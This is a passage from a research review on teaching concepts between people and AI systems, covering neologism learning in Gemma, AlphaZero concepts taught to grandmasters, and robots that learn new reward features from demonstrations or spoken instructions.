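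The experiment should also carry out the corrections. For each description, the researchers could collect new demonstrations that vary whatever the person blamed, retrain the policy and test it in new scenes. If the new demonstrations often repair the policy even when the person blamed the wrong feature, such mistakes matter less than the predictions suggest.

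## Can people and machines acquire the missing concepts?

People could learn to recognise an unnamed feature that drives a machine's choices, and a robot could learn a feature that its owner cares about but its designers left out. Researchers have tried both, mostly with language models, a chess program and robot arms that plan with a short list of features. Nobody seems to have taught people a concept taken from a robot policy and then checked whether it helps them correct the policy.

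### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues regard understanding AI as a problem of communication between parties with different concepts, and they propose coining words to address it. Chess players developed terms such as "fork" and "pin" over many shared games, and their discussions would be long-winded without them. Hewitt and colleagues expect that people will need new terms to discuss the play of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

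In their view, a useful word is neither too specific nor too general, and it combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". The concept must also be one the learner can't yet grasp alone but can grasp with help, an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

Existing words might be enough, since a long description can stand in for a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. Existing words are enough for the mug robot, because "the left half of the table" is already short, but the owner doesn't think of it. A new word would help more where people have no concept for the feature driving the policy, as may have been true of AlphaGo's move 37.

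People can also use a word without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a word only lets people refer to a concept, and that understanding it is a separate problem. A family could call whatever makes its robot fail "glimming", and sensibly remark that the robot glims more in the evening, without being able to predict the next failure.

It is also unclear when people would stop coining words. Hewitt and colleagues themselves write that there are infinitely many concepts to understand about language models, but most people in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted no more than 32 concepts in an explanation. Languages drop words nobody uses, which might limit the number, but this favours concepts that come up often, as category utility does. A feature that is active in one run out of a thousand would rarely get a name, even if the robot drops a kettle of boiling water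 in that run.

### Teaching a language model a word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model from Google. Their method has five steps:

1. **Add a token to the model's vocabulary.** Its embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single".
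2. **Collect pairs of answers to ordinary questions.** One answer shows the behaviour, such as flattery, and the other is what the model normally writes. Each question ends with "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ is the new token.
3. **Train the embedding and nothing else.** Gradient descent adjusts it until the model is more likely to write the first kind of answer and less inclined to write the second.
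4. **Ask the model what the word means.** It can list synonyms or answer a questionnaire.
5. **Put the description back in the prompt in place of the word**, and measure whether the behaviour remains.

The rest of the model stays fixed, so it responds exactly as before to any prompt without the new word.

The researchers scored each word, and each description, by how much of the gap between normal and training answers it closed:

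share of gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for one word averaged 1.2. A prompt that lowers Gemma's average to 15.8 closes (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65%, of the gap.

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
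| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The words themselves worked well, except the one for long answers. The long descriptions worked nearly as well on average, even though Gemma had never trained on a description of any of the words.

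The descriptions may have worked partly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model than Gemma. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini turned the answers into a description. The questions contained the phrase that triggers the behaviour, so Gemma may have flattered the questioner while answering, and Gemini could have inferred the word's meaning from the flattery. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with "like". The synonyms, which came from Gemma alone, did much worse than the descriptions.

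### Synonyms that surprise people

In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word trained on single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was wrong until they asked for "a lack answer" and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu named three ingredients and ended with "Repeat." The same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the new word.

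Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, reports that a plain request for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" may therefore be a better description of what the model learned than the researchers' own label.

Some of the odder synonyms may be leftovers from the words the embeddings started from. The embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The "single" group closed at most 5% of the gap, so it is not evidence of a hidden meaning. The "accurate" group closed between 27% and 57%, but a person asked for a precise answer might also keep it short.

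Putting a description back in the prompt tests whether it has the right effect on one measure, but a description can have that effect without being accurate. For example, the description of the word for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, presumably because gibberish is a wrong answer to almost any question, but it could still be a poor account of what Gemma had learned from intentionally incorrect answers.

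### Can a new word carry an unfamiliar concept?

Most of these words stand for things people can already name, so the results are easy to check, but they don't show that the method can convey a concept people lack.

Two other experiments come closer. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on the answers that Gemma rated highest. Gemma rated answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the prompt asked for "extremely" this quality, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" this quality. In one case, asking for "extremely not" this quality made Gemma refuse to provide a tiramisu recipe, which fits the low ratings it often gave refusals.

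The other word in the neologism learning study stood for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. With this word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers met the condition, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples. People can't tell whether an answer meets the condition by reading it, so the word lets them control a property they don't understand.

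New words also combined less well than ordinary ones. When prompted for an answer that was short, full of numbers and probable under Gemini, the model gave a short answer 39% of the time, compared with 74% when prompted only for shortness. Packing numbers into a short answer is hard, though, so the new words may not be the only cause of the drop.

An engineer could in principle train a vision-language-action (VLA) model to respond to a new word, since VLAs take written instructions. But Grant and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with no instruction when the task was clear from the scene. A new word would probably have little effect when the policy barely uses the instruction.

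### How did researchers extract concepts from AlphaZero?

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, took concepts from inside a machine and taught them to people. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that compares many possible sequences of moves. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that was stronger all along the sequence the program preferred than along sequences it rejected:

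minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z*⁺_*t* ≥ *v*·*z*⁻_*t* at every depth *t*

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations in the preferred and rejected sequences, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, which keeps the concept simple. In practice the constraints need some margin, since *v* = 0 would otherwise satisfy them. For concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of the program disagreed about the best move.

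Most of the directions they found were useless or familiar, so they applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions that exemplify the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. The researchers compared it with a student that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
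- **Novelty.** The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games through the same network, and tried to reconstruct *v* from the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of the concepts survived both filters. However, the novelty filter compares games and doesn't measure what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky under time pressure. The surviving concepts are therefore unusual in human play but may not be new to people.

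Passing the filters also doesn't show that a concept drives AlphaZero's choices. In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues tested this for strategic themes that chess players had already named. They pushed the network's activations along the direction for a theme, and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. They did not report the same intervention for the new concepts they taught to people.

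### What did four grandmasters learn?

The participants were four of the world's best players, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
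|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance exposes Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn advance, the sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

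None of the players received descriptions of the concepts, which the researchers found hard to describe without oversimplifying. If the players learned them, they have concepts without words for them, the reverse of the situation of the family with the glimming robot.

Over all four players, correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small for their counts. Scores went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and went down for two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the changes were spread as evenly as possible, the standard error would be about 0.32, making the gain at most 2.7 standard errors instead of seven. That is still more than chance would usually produce, though concepts studied by the same player aren't fully independent.

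The bigger problem is that the human study had no control group. Nobody solved the second set of puzzles without first studying AlphaZero's lines, or after studying lines from unrelated positions instead, although the network student did have the latter comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, but reply that top players do this anyway. Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, testing them on one another's puzzles would have helped to settle the question.

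The scores may also understate what the players learned, because some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong. The study makes it plausible that experts can learn a machine's concepts from examples, but four people are too few to show how often this works.

### Showing a robot a missing feature

People can also teach machines the missing concepts. A robot designed to be cautious ignores a person's push when the robot's listed features can't explain it. In Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues' *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot instead prompts the person to teach it the missing feature.

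Suppose someone pushes the arm away from a laptop, and the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop. It asks for "feature traces". For each trace, the person puts the arm where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, and guides it to where the feature is weak. A small network then learns a function φ that falls along each trace. The method models the probability that state *s* has more of the feature than state *s*′ as

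P(*s* ≻ *s*′) = *e*^φ(*s*) / (*e*^φ(*s*) + *e*^φ(*s*′))

Every pair of states in a trace provides one comparison, so an average trace of 39 states gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons, and ten traces give more than 7,000. The robot then uses the original push to estimate how much the new feature matters.

The robot recovered the intended reward more accurately from an expert's traces than from full demonstrations of the task. Twelve other people taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the expert's (*p* = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

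All twelve participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop probably knows why, but knowing what they care about is different from knowing what drives the robot. The owner of the mug robot could teach it a perfect "red" feature without suspecting that the robot goes left.

A taught feature can also contain its own shortcut. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train the network on both positions and orientations because the two were spuriously correlated in the data, so they gave it one or the other, depending on the feature. An ordinary owner might not know which to choose.

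*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the method so that a person can teach a robot a task from scratch, first teaching it the features one at a time and then how to combine them.

### Teaching features in words

Newer methods often use language. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person says something like "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and a language model edits the robot's list of features. If no feature on the list covers the instruction, the model adds distance from the laptop and writes code to compute it. It then broadens this feature to cover all electronics and removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a bowl.

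Broadening is useful because people tend to use basic-level names. An owner who says "laptop" may also mean phones and tablets, and the robot can't tell from the word alone. The language model has to infer what else to include, and it may include too much if the owner cares only about the laptop.

The paper compares this method with one that can only add features, scoring the robot's path from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In simple simulated scenes, the add-only method scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature needed broadening. When the only fault was an irrelevant feature, it scored 0.95, although it could not remove that feature. A robot can therefore behave almost perfectly with a faulty feature list, and the leftover feature might matter more in another scene.

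*CIVIL* (2025) is meant for robots that learn from camera images. While demonstrating a task, people use physical markers and language to indicate what matters, and the method filters other details out of the images. This could remove a shortcut that nobody has thought of, such as a shadow on the wall, because the person doesn't have to name what to remove. But the filter would keep the red mug and its position.

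Some recent methods teach a robot how much a feature matters but do not teach it new features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses people's preferences to clarify features that earlier teaching left unclear. It starts from a list of candidate features, as does the method of Merker and colleagues, in which the robot names the feature it is uncertain about.

*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) proposes a score for the gap between what a person meant to teach and what the robot learned. A language model extracts key terms from the person's instructions and matches them to concepts that the system marks as learned or not learned. If "red" and "mug" were both marked as learned, the score could show little mismatch even if the robot had actually learned to go left.

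### What does each approach need?

| Approach | Examples | Access to the machine | Human time | Evidence that the concept is a driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word for a language model | 2,100 training examples per word, written largely by another model | Gradients, to train one embedding | Little, once someone has defined the behaviour | The word changes the answers |
| Concepts from AlphaZero | Preferred and rejected sequences of moves | Activations, search results and earlier versions | 36 to 48 hard puzzles per grandmaster | Interventions for known themes only |
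| Feature traces | About ten traces per feature | An editable reward, and the positions of the arm and objects | Moving the arm through each trace | The robot plans with the feature |
| Spoken edits to a feature list | A sentence, plus demonstrations to set the weights | An editable list of features | A sentence per correction, plus the demonstrations | The robot plans with the feature |

The last column matters most for correction. When a robot plans with an explicit reward, a new feature affects its behavior once the feature has enough weight to change the plan. An engineer can set that weight to zero and see what changes. A VLA has no explicit list of weighted features, so teaching it a concept doesn't guarantee that the concept will affect its movements.

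Putting a new word in a prompt changes a language model's answers, but this doesn't show that the same concept influenced the model's answers before anyone coined the word. Explaining why a policy fails requires identifying the concept that was already influencing its behavior.

The closest example is the work on teaching people AlphaZero's concepts, and the same procedure might work for a robot. Researchers could look for a direction in the policy's activations that separates failed runs from successful ones, then teach it to people with examples, while a control group studies runs chosen at random. They would have to use activations from before the failure, because otherwise the direction might only reflect that the robot's arm has already missed.

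Researchers should also clamp the direction before teaching it to anyone. Ahmed and colleagues found features in π0.5 that reliably predicted a movement but pushed the arm the opposite way when clamped. A person could learn to recognise such a feature perfectly and still adjust it the wrong way.
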